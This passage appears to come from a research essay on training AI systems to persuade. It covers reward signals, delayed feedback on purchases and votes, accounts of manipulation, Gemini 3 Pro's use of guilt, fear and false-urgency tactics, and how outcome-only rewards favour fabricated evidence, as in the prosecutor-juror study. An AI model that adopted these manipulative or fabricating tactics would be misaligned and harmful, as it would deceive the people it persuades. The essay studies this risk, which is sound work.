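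The March experiment is more informative because it tested each strategy on about 1,000 people. The researchers tested whether the strategies differed in their effect on signing and got a test statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7. This suggests that about a third of the observed variation was noise. Correcting for that would raise the correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.22, assuming the effects on support contained little noise.

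The strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation for attitude change to predict. Their effects on support varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. A set of messages that included some very weak ones might show a clearer relationship. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, found that the AI models changed opinions more than professional canvassers did and also had a larger effect on donations.

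Some strategies had no significant effect on support for the petition, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. This finding doesn't depend on the correlation. A developer who looked only at the survey would have rejected some of these strategies as useless. The evidence that facts get fewer signatures than other strategies is weaker, because it comes mainly from the March experiment. In September, facts did about as well as the random instructions.

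### Training on opinions or on signatures

Suppose a system starts by using each message in the invented example half the time, and its developer rewards it for the rise in support. The scores are 6 and 1, with an average of 3.5, so training makes the facts more common. Ye and Benton's formula gives the direction of the first change in signatures:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{true}}\,A_{\text{stand-in}}\right]=\tfrac12(100)(2.5)+\tfrac12(200)(-2.5)=-125$$

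The result is negative, so signatures fall. Once the system uses only facts, support rises by an average of 6 points, up from 3.5, while extra signatures have dropped from 150 per 1,000 people to 100.

Training on opinions may do less harm than this suggests. In March, the facts strategy produced about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the best strategy. A campaign that chose it because of a survey would have missed some signatures but gained far more than by doing nothing.

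The same concern applies to the reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. The model was trained on changes in opinion and made replies more informative, and it may have favoured the kind of reply that did least to increase signing in March. The researchers did not test whether it made people more likely to act, so its 2.32-point gain is evidence only about opinions.

Developers can avoid this problem for actions that are quick and easy to record. A petition website can show within minutes whether someone has signed, so a developer could give each conversation a reward of 1 for a signature and 0 otherwise. A campaign that already collects signatures online would not need to pay for a survey.

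However, a yes-or-no result, such as whether someone signs, carries less information than a rating. If about half of people sign, detecting the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst March strategies would take about 700 people per strategy. Detecting the largest gap in support would take only about 75, assuming a correlation of 0.87 between people's ratings before and after the conversation. A developer with a small budget therefore has a reason to use surveys, even if the goal is signatures. Asking people whether they intend to sign might be a reasonable compromise, since O'Keefe found intentions an especially good guide to behaviour.

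A system rewarded for signatures would probably become better at mobilising supporters than at winning over opponents. A campaign that wanted both could reward both outcomes and weight each one, as social media feeds do with likes and replies. But signatures may be a poor stand-in for other actions. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but not significantly more likely to donate. A developer who wants donations would do better to reward donations. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

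## Delay between a message and a vote or purchase

A petition website records a signature within minutes of a persuasive conversation. Shops and political campaigns usually wait longer for a purchase or a vote, and a campaign never learns how a particular person voted. Premise 4, that what developers can measure is close enough to what matters, is therefore harder to satisfy for some goals than for others.

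Developers who train a system on votes or purchases face four separate obstacles. The outcome may come after they have already changed the system. It may be so rare that they learn nothing from most messages. They may be unable to observe it. Other things, such as a discount or a friend's advice, may also cause or prevent it.

| Outcome | When it appears | Who can see it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
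| Click | Within seconds | The website | Reveals little about what the person wants |
| Purchase | Hours to weeks later | The seller | Rare, and some buyers needed no persuading |
| Turnout | At the election, perhaps months later | Anyone with access to voter records, in countries that open them | One result per person per election |
| Choice of candidate | At the election, and only as a total for each area | Nobody but the voter | The ballot is secret |

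### Purchases that may still come

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Olivier Chapelle, 2014) notes that people may buy something up to a month after seeing an advertisement. A company that trains a model on yesterday's clicks therefore doesn't know which of them will lead to a purchase. If it waits only a day, it will label many future buyers as non-buyers. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) explains that if the company waits a month, its model will be out of date because prices, seasons and campaigns change.

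Chapelle dealt with this by training two models together. One predicts whether a person will buy, and the other predicts how long a buyer will take. Suppose a person has a probability $p$ of buying eventually, and buyers' delays follow an exponential curve with an average of $m$ days. If the person has bought nothing after $t$ days, the probability of a later purchase is

$$P(\text{will still buy})=\frac{p\,e^{-t/m}}{1-p+p\,e^{-t/m}}$$

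If someone has a $p=10\%$ chance of ever buying and the average delay is 5 days, they still have an 8.3% chance of buying after one day without a purchase. After 15 days, the chance is about 0.6%. The model should therefore learn almost nothing from one day without a purchase, but it can treat 15 days without one as a refusal.

A single exponential curve can fit real delays poorly. In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) found that 58.7% of purchases and similar actions came on the first day, and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An exponential curve with the same first-day share would put only 0.2% after the first week. Newer systems therefore estimate the shape of the delay from data.

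One such system runs at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe how it predicts purchases and other actions within 30 days of a click, although it updates every hour. It relies on the relationship

$$\text{rate so far}=\text{30-day rate}\times\text{share of the 30-day total that has arrived}$$

If 0.3% of recent clicks have led to a purchase so far, the 30-day rate could be 0.6%, with half the purchases already made, or 1.2%, with only a quarter made. The system can't tell which from recent clicks alone, so it estimates delays from purchases that followed older clicks. It also has to adjust for changes in traffic. If a shop doubled its advertising yesterday, more of today's purchases than usual will come soon after a click, even if buyers are no quicker than before.

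In Kuaishou's data, only 0.64% of 174 million clicks led to one of these actions within 30 days. The system achieved between 73% and 90% of the improvement that knowing every outcome immediately would have brought, depending on the measure of accuracy. In an eight-day live test, it increased the number of actions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%, compared with a model that already corrected for delay. A large platform can therefore manage a delay of up to a month, as long as someone eventually records the purchase and can match it to the click. The same records could train a system that writes advertisements, although Li and colleagues used them to predict who would buy.

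### Buyers who would have bought anyway

A delay model predicts whether someone will buy after a click, but doesn't show whether the advertisement caused the purchase. A system rewarded for purchases could earn high rewards by finding people who had already decided to buy. To measure persuasion, an advertiser needs a randomly assigned control group, and the groups must be very large because purchases vary so much.

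The earlier formula for sample size can be rewritten for a percentage increase. If $c$ is the standard deviation of spending divided by its average, and $r$ is the relative increase to detect, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,c^2}{r^2}$$

people. Suppose a shop's customers spend an average of \$10 a month, with a standard deviation of \$100 because most buy nothing and a few buy a great deal. An advertisement costs 10 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of any extra sales as profit. The advertisement breaks even if it raises spending by 20 cents, or 2%. Here $c$ is 10 and $r$ is 0.02, so reliably detecting that increase takes 4 million people in each group. With a million in each, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 28 cents either way, so the shop often couldn't tell a profitable advertisement from a useless one.

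A developer can still learn from uncertain comparisons, but a small firm could struggle to train a system on its sales. A firm selling one expensive product to a few hundred customers would have even less data.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Researchers can try to predict a late outcome from several early ones instead of waiting for it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses two datasets. An older dataset contains people's early responses and eventual outcomes, but need not record who received the treatment. A new experiment records who received the treatment and how they responded early on, but has no late outcomes yet.

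The older data provide a prediction, called the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\right]$$

where $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early responses and $X$ the person's background before treatment. The researchers then calculate this prediction for everyone in the new experiment. If they assigned the treatment at random, the estimated late effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{treated}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{control}\right]$$

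Besides fair assignment, this depends on two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that, among people with the same background and early responses, knowing who received the treatment would not help predict the late outcome. Comparability means that early responses predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate how the method can fail. Suppose that in older data from informative advertisements, 10% of people who clicked went on to buy, compared with 0.1% of those who didn't click. A new advertisement raises clicks from 20 to 40 per 1,000 viewers.

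| Per 1,000 viewers | Clicks | Purchases the index predicts | Purchases if the extra clicks are idle curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old advertisement | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| New advertisement | 40 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The index predicts two extra purchases. But if the new advertisement is clickbait, the 20 extra visitors may be no more likely to buy than people who never clicked, in which case sales would stay the same. Surrogacy then fails, because a click on the new advertisement is only about half as likely to lead to a purchase as a click on the old one. If the clickbait also drove away a few people who would have bought, clicks would rise while sales fell, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

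Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably help, because curious visitors tend to leave quickly. Even with more measurements, though, heavy use this week may predict heavy use next year without causing it, because people with a lot of free time may use a service heavily in both periods. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such hidden causes makes the index overestimate late effects.

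### How well early results have worked

The surrogate index has done well in some tests. Athey and colleagues tried it on a Californian job-training experiment whose long-term results were already known. Employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters gave estimates close to the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. In a commercial case, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after one month the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Using revenue from the first one to six months directly to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

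*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the surrogate index at Netflix by comparing decisions based on two weeks of data with those based on two months. Of the changes the index identified as improvements, 79% also counted as improvements at two months, but the index missed 35% of the improvements found at two months. Two months is also much shorter than the wait for many elections.

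The broadest evidence comes from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The participants thought that changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. They also found that an outcome's early value was often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value, for example when using this week's visits to predict next year's. The participants were drawing on experience at their own companies, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic evidence is public.

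The exceptions they list are relevant to persuasion because several involve content that attracts people at first and later disappoints them. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the controls on clickbait and pages full of advertisements mattered most. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months. Platform experiments typically last between three days and three months, and many would have ended too early to detect the reversal at Facebook.

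Training can also break the link between an early result and a late one. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise without people becoming more attached to the service. A persuasive system rewarded through a surrogate index would have the same incentive to raise the early signal by any means that worked. Developers would need to keep running some long experiments to check whether the index still predicted the outcome they wanted.

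### Elections

In countries with accessible voter records, a campaign can contact people at random and later look up who voted, but not whom they voted for. If half of people vote, reliably detecting a 1 percentage point rise in turnout takes 40,000 people in each group, as calculated earlier. Detecting a rise of 0.2 points would take a million in each group.

Delay is a greater problem for votes than for purchases, because elections are infrequent. Once a shop has waited a month for its first complete results, it gets more every day. Training a system in ten rounds, each using turnout at a new national election, would take 40 years if elections were held every four years. Local elections would provide more results, but from different voters with different reasons for voting.

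Campaigns could build a surrogate index for turnout by matching earlier survey answers to records of who voted. They can't build one for candidate choice, because ballots are secret and no older dataset shows how individuals voted. The best substitute is to ask people how they voted, but the index would then predict another survey answer.

Official results are available for small areas, so a campaign could randomly assign whole precincts to be contacted or not. Suppose a precinct's vote share varies with a standard deviation of 3 points after adjusting for its past results. If the campaign reached every voter and changed 1 vote in 100, it would need about 144 precincts in each group to detect the 1-point change reliably. If it reached only one voter in ten, with the same success rate among them, the vote share would move by 0.1 points and it would need about 14,400 precincts in each group.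 Such an experiment might show that a programme of conversations had worked, but not which conversations were responsible.

Field results give reason to doubt that survey effects carry over in full. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive of survey tests, advertisements raised stated support for candidates, but Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect of real campaign contact was zero. People outside a survey may ignore a message, forget it or hear the other side's reply before they vote. The studies also cover different kinds of contact, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much an effect shrinks by election day.

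AI systems can hold longer exchanges than most campaign contacts allow. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, as evidence that AI can shift voters' preferences. Candidate preferences are closer to votes than policy opinions are, but they can still change before an election. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of AI on higher-stakes outcomes, such as the choice of candidate, to future research.

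A campaign could still use a system trained on stated preferences, even though the effects of conversations fade and elections are infrequent. It could limit the fading by holding the conversations in the final week before the vote. But it could do little to check whether ten more rounds of training had won more votes or only produced more agreeable survey answers.

### How long the influence of AI lasts

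Researchers can measure how much of a message's effect lasts through part of the delay by contacting participants again. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this one month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in political attitudes remained.

In September 2026, the researchers invited back everyone from the 2026 comparison of AI with debaters, canvassers and ordinary people. Five to ten months after their conversations (the median was ten), 2,782 people rated their opinions again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the follow-up results.

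| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At follow-up, AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, and many original participants didn't take part. But people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans, and AI's lead remained when the researchers accounted for differences in who dropped out.

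The remaining effect is small, but it helps answer one of Barnes's objections to measuring opinions straight after a conversation, that people don't always believe what they say. Participants who were only being polite, or had guessed what the researchers wanted, would probably not have kept giving the same answers for months. Politeness could still explain some of the much larger effect that disappeared.

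The two follow-ups suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost about 60% of its size every month, almost none of the original 12.9 points would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

Like the loss between attitudes and behaviour, fading does little harm in training if it leaves the ranking of messages unchanged. AI was still ahead of humans at the follow-up, which is mildly encouraging for a developer but doesn't show that the best of several AI messages would still be the best months later. Using the later rating as the reward would avoid this uncertainty, but detecting an effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting one of 12.9 points, even if opinions are no more variable at the later date.

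The donation experiment found no detectable effect on what people gave from a second bonus, offered about four and a half months after the conversations. The AI's lead over the canvassers was then 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). This would matter little to a charity that collects donations during the conversation, but one that wants monthly donations would need to know whether people keep giving.

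### Fast feedback for sales, little for votes

Developers can get fast feedback when the action they want is recorded and happens during the conversation or soon after it, as with clicks, signatures, small donations and many online purchases. Even when buyers take weeks to decide, a large seller receives a steady supply of results and can model the delay. The seller's main difficulty is estimating how many of those purchases would have happened without the message.

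Turnout records are reliable but infrequent, and measuring lasting changes of opinion requires follow-up surveys, which cost more and are less able to detect an effect. Developers get almost no direct feedback on how an individual conversation affected someone's choice of candidate. Premise 4 is therefore much more likely to hold for a system trained to sell than for one trained to win elections. A system trained to win elections would have to learn mainly from stated preferences, which its developers could check against real votes only occasionally and for large groups.

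## Rational persuasion and manipulation

A system trained on sales, signatures or survey answers could learn to improve those results with good arguments or with tricks, and its score would be the same either way. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can weigh. Philosophers generally agree that manipulation works differently, but they disagree about how. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main accounts. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, defends one of them.

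### Five accounts of manipulation

Several philosophers define manipulation as influence that makes a person's reasoning worse, because one common alternative is too narrow and another is too broad. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The narrow definition says that manipulation bypasses a person's deliberation entirely, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. This excludes most everyday manipulation, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about the decision. The broad definition counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which would include dressing well for a job interview.

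Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition fits the effects of wording. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than that 10% die, and few would realise that the phrasing had swayed them. The definition does not fit nagging or peer pressure well, because both are easy to notice.

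In 1996, Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Nagging is again hard to fit under the definition, because a parent who finally buys a nagging child a phone to get some peace may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 version covers such cases by adding another kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement.

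Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) give the example of a patient who takes a medicine because refusing would obviously upset the doctor. The patient could refuse but finds it awkward, and is still not convinced that the medicine is the best choice. Most of these philosophers regard pressure as only one form of manipulation.

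Michael Klenk (2022) focuses on the persuader's attitude. He argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. A manipulator might use a sound argument, but only because it works.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. He treats it as a matter of degree, with clear examples at one end and no sharp boundary.

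### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who tested Gemini 3 Pro, treat it as a special case of manipulation. People can also manipulate without any falsehood, for instance by playing on someone's guilt.

Coercion works by restricting a person's options. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver distinguish it from manipulative pressure by its strength, because coercion involves incentives that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist. A mugger's victim usually understands the situation and has a good reason to hand over the wallet.

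Nudging is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people make better choices, such as placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders of nudges point out that some food has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this doesn't necessarily make it harmless to choose the food deliberately. For example, a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Some nudges only inform people, while others exploit biases they are unaware of, and philosophers have not agreed on which mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

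### Four test cases

Suppose a railway company uses a chatbot to win support for a new line. The chatbot could quote an invented figure for the jobs the line will create. It could give five true points in favour and leave out true points against. Or it could make 37 true claims in 15 minutes, which is too many for most people to check and about as many as the AI made per conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments. For comparison, suppose a health service shows a smoker an accurate and frightening photograph of lung disease. The table applies the five accounts to these cases, taking "bypassing reason" in its strict sense.

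| Manipulation as | False statistic | One-sided true facts | Accurate, frightening warning | True claims too fast to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No, if the smoker still weighs it up | Only if the number of claims persuades by itself |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless it is easy to check | Yes, if the selection is hard to notice | No | Yes, if listeners don't notice the effect of the volume |
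| Faulty mental state | Yes | Yes, if they leave a false overall picture | No, if the fear fits the danger | Yes, if they create unjustified confidence |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | No | Only if they wear the listener down |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the persuader did not care whether it was true | Yes, if chosen only for their effect | Yes, if chosen only for its effect | Yes, if chosen only for their effect |

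The false statistic is the most clearly wrong of the four, but it isn't manipulation under two of the accounts, because the listener reasons about the figure in the usual way and nobody pressures her. Defenders of those accounts can still condemn it as deception.

Whether the one-sided facts are manipulative depends largely on how the chatbot presents itself. If it says it works for the railway company, the listener can allow for the bias, but if it poses as a neutral adviser, she has no reason to suspect that it left anything out. On Noggle's account, the omissions matter only if they mislead her about the case as a whole. That seems right, because every argument leaves something out.

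Few people would object to the health warning. It doesn't pressure smokers the way a threat does, because the danger comes from smoking, not from the health service. On Klenk's account, though, whether the warning is manipulative depends on why officials chose the photograph, so nobody can tell from the photograph alone. The warning is manipulative if they chose the photograph only because it scored best in a test, but not if they chose it because it shows what smoking does.

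Whether a stream of true claims is rational persuasion or manipulation depends on why more claims might persuade better, which researchers haven't settled. If longer lists work because they are more likely to include the argument that suits a listener, that is rational persuasion. But listeners might instead treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and could then become more confident than the evidence justifies without hearing anything false. Researchers could test this by giving some people one strong argument and others the same argument among 30 irrelevant facts. If the irrelevant facts increased the effect, the increase would come from the number of claims alone.

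### Intentions that an AI system may lack

To apply some accounts of manipulation, an observer must know what the persuader was trying to do. Renzo requires intentional interference. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt to produce a mental state that the persuader regards as faulty, and other philosophers require a hidden intention. It is unclear whether a language model has intentions or beliefs of this kind. Jason Hanna and others ask instead whether the mental state really is faulty, which an observer can often judge without knowing what the persuader thought. Observers can also judge whether an influence was hidden or bypassed reason largely from its effect on the listener.

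Manipulation may not require a conscious intention, even in people. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, but not consciously. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases, votes for a candidate or time on a platform. Such an algorithm could easily arrive at tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence merely resembles manipulation. Klenk's account applies more directly, because the algorithm keeps whatever works, regardless of whether it gives people reasons.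 Others would attribute the manipulation to careless designers.

This is a strength of Klenk's account, but it also means that whether a message counts as manipulative depends on how someone chose it rather than on its effect on the reader. By that standard, a pharmacy that chose its vaccination reminder purely by response rate might be manipulating its customers, even if the reminder was true and useful. For testing AI systems, an account based on the listener's mental state seems more practical, because researchers can compare what people believe after a conversation with what the evidence supports.

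### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from how a persuader influences someone, and damages that person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is a resulting change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. If a friend manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner, she suffers process harm but is better off. A client can also lose money without any process harm, when an honest adviser gives good reasons for an investment that then fails.

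Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm. Cohen, however, argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Measuring the process still has a practical advantage, since developers can observe a model's tactics before they release it.

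### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. They randomly assigned about a third of the 10,101 participants to the one-sided cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had an undisclosed goal of moving them towards one side. They instructed one version of the model to use specific manipulative tactics, while they told the other only to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

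To measure the process, the researchers had another language model look for eight tactics, which they call cues, in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on other people or institutions
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a goal. If the cues were spread evenly at random, over a third of the goal-only model's five-reply conversations would contain at least one, despite the instruction not to deceive.

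The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. Only people who began on the opposite side could change sides.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: willing to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
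| Investment: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked some of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers report these effects as odds ratios. In the investment studies, 327 people changed their preferred fund after talking to the model with manipulative instructions and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. With the cards, 153 changed and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio was therefore 3.44 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.51). It was 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health.

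In the health studies, the model with only a goal was no better than the cards at changing people's preferences and worse at strengthening preferences they already had. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

More frequent manipulation did not consistently produce more success. In the policy studies, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but didn't significantly change any outcome. Across all three subjects, the two versions of the model differed significantly in only three of 12 comparisons, none of which concerned behaviour.

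This is weaker evidence that manipulative tactics don't work than it may appear. The gap in how many people changed sides on policy was about 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 10, so the tactics could have had a worthwhile effect. The instructions to manipulate made the most difference in the health studies, where they raised the share of people who changed their preference from 41% to 55%. We don't know how far they increased the cues there, because the researchers had validated the judging model only on policy conversations and so didn't count cues in the health studies.

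People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. The researchers corrected these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they did not adjust for the number of tests. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal would not have caused the failure to persuade.

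The judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set with many borderline ones. When experts labelled a small number of those replies, their agreement was 0.15 with the judging model and slightly below 0 with laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The count of cues is therefore least reliable where philosophers also disagree.

The list of cues also misses three of the four test cases. It includes exaggerated dangers and false promises, but not false statistics in general, one-sided facts or a stream of claims too fast to check. It rightly leaves out the fourth case, the frightening but accurate warning. Every condition, including the cards, was also one-sided, so a low rate of cues doesn't show that the model persuaded people rationally.

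Participants' ratings suggest that some of the chatbot's influence was hidden. After the policy conversations, people tended to agree that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective, even though it was arguing for one side. The average rating was 3.70 out of 5 for the model given only a goal and 3.50 for the one given manipulative instructions.

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combined the conditions, so the differences may have less to do with how AI affects people than with how readily people in each country donate or invest.

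### Where rules and companies draw the line

European law relies mainly on outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The article can apply even if a system distorts people's behaviour without having that as its objective, so regulators may not need to show the system's intent. Because the harm must be significant, a trick that leads someone to make a trivial purchase would probably be legal. Akbulut and colleagues also classify the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as outcome-based.

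Google DeepMind also defines its own threshold by results. The company added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a substantial change. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments bear on whether a model can change beliefs and behaviour, but choices about small bonuses reveal little about severe harm. Google DeepMind recommends against very costly security for such models, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to have other defences.

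OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked in its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Three categories remain. Under the first version, a model would have reached the highest risk level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI planned to manage the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*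 still linked to the 2025 update.

The risk does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI defines capability levels for the other three but not for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. Monitoring could reveal an organised campaign that a laboratory test would miss, but only after the campaign had begun.

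OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, address the process of persuasion more directly. In October 2026, the company reorganised them around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new rules, models should help users make their own decisions and be open about what they do and don't know. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect them.

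## Why a reward for outcomes alone cannot tell persuasion from manipulation

Rules such as OpenAI's describe how a model should treat people, but an outcome-only reward depends solely on how far a message moves them.

### Equal changes of belief earn equal rewards

Suppose a developer scores each conversation by the change in the listener's belief:

$$R=\mu_T-\mu_0$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the probability the listener gives to a claim before the first message, and $\mu_T$ is the probability after the last. Two messages that produce the same change receive the same reward, even if one contains sound evidence and the other is invented, so training on $R$ alone does not favor the honest one.

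Collecting more scores doesn't help tell persuasion from manipulation. If a railway company's chatbot says a new line will create 4,000 jobs, listeners who can't check the figure will react the same way whether it is correct or the company made it up. Even a million conversations would produce the same scores in both cases, and training on those scores would produce the same chatbot.

The argument is weaker when listeners can check what they are told. Someone who catches a lie will probably believe the speaker less, which lowers the reward. A reward for outcomes alone therefore discourages dishonesty only to the extent that listeners notice it and mind.

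Suppose that sound evidence raises belief by 0.20 and a fabrication raises it by 0.25. Training will then make the fabrication more common. To prevent this, the developer could subtract 0.2 from the reward whenever a judge, human or automated, catches a fabrication. If the judge catches a share $q$ of them, the average reward for a fabrication is $0.25-0.2q$, which is less than the 0.20 for sound evidence only if the judge catches more than a quarter of fabrications.

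Judges also make mistakes about honest messages. If the fabrication's advantage is $\Delta$, the penalty is $\lambda$ and the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest messages, honesty pays better only when

$$\lambda(q-f)>\Delta$$

A judge who catches 40% of fabrications but also flags 20% of honest messages would fail this test, because the 0.2 gap between those rates times the 0.2 penalty is 0.04, less than fabrication's advantage of 0.05. Raising the penalty to 1 would remove that advantage, but sound evidence would then earn an average reward of zero, the same as saying nothing.

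### A prosecutor rewarded for convincing a juror

Boyi Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models on a reward of this kind. (Jason Wei, who proposed the verifier's law, is a different researcher.) They used the same Old Bailey trial records, from 1674 to 1913, as Cheng, Shen and colleagues. Each of their 1,221 cases has a numbered list of evidence, so a judge can spot an invented fact by checking the list.

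The model in training played a prosecutor who could see the list, and a larger model played a juror who could not. The prosecutor argued for conviction over three exchanges, and the juror gave a probability of guilt after each one. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The prosecutor's instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

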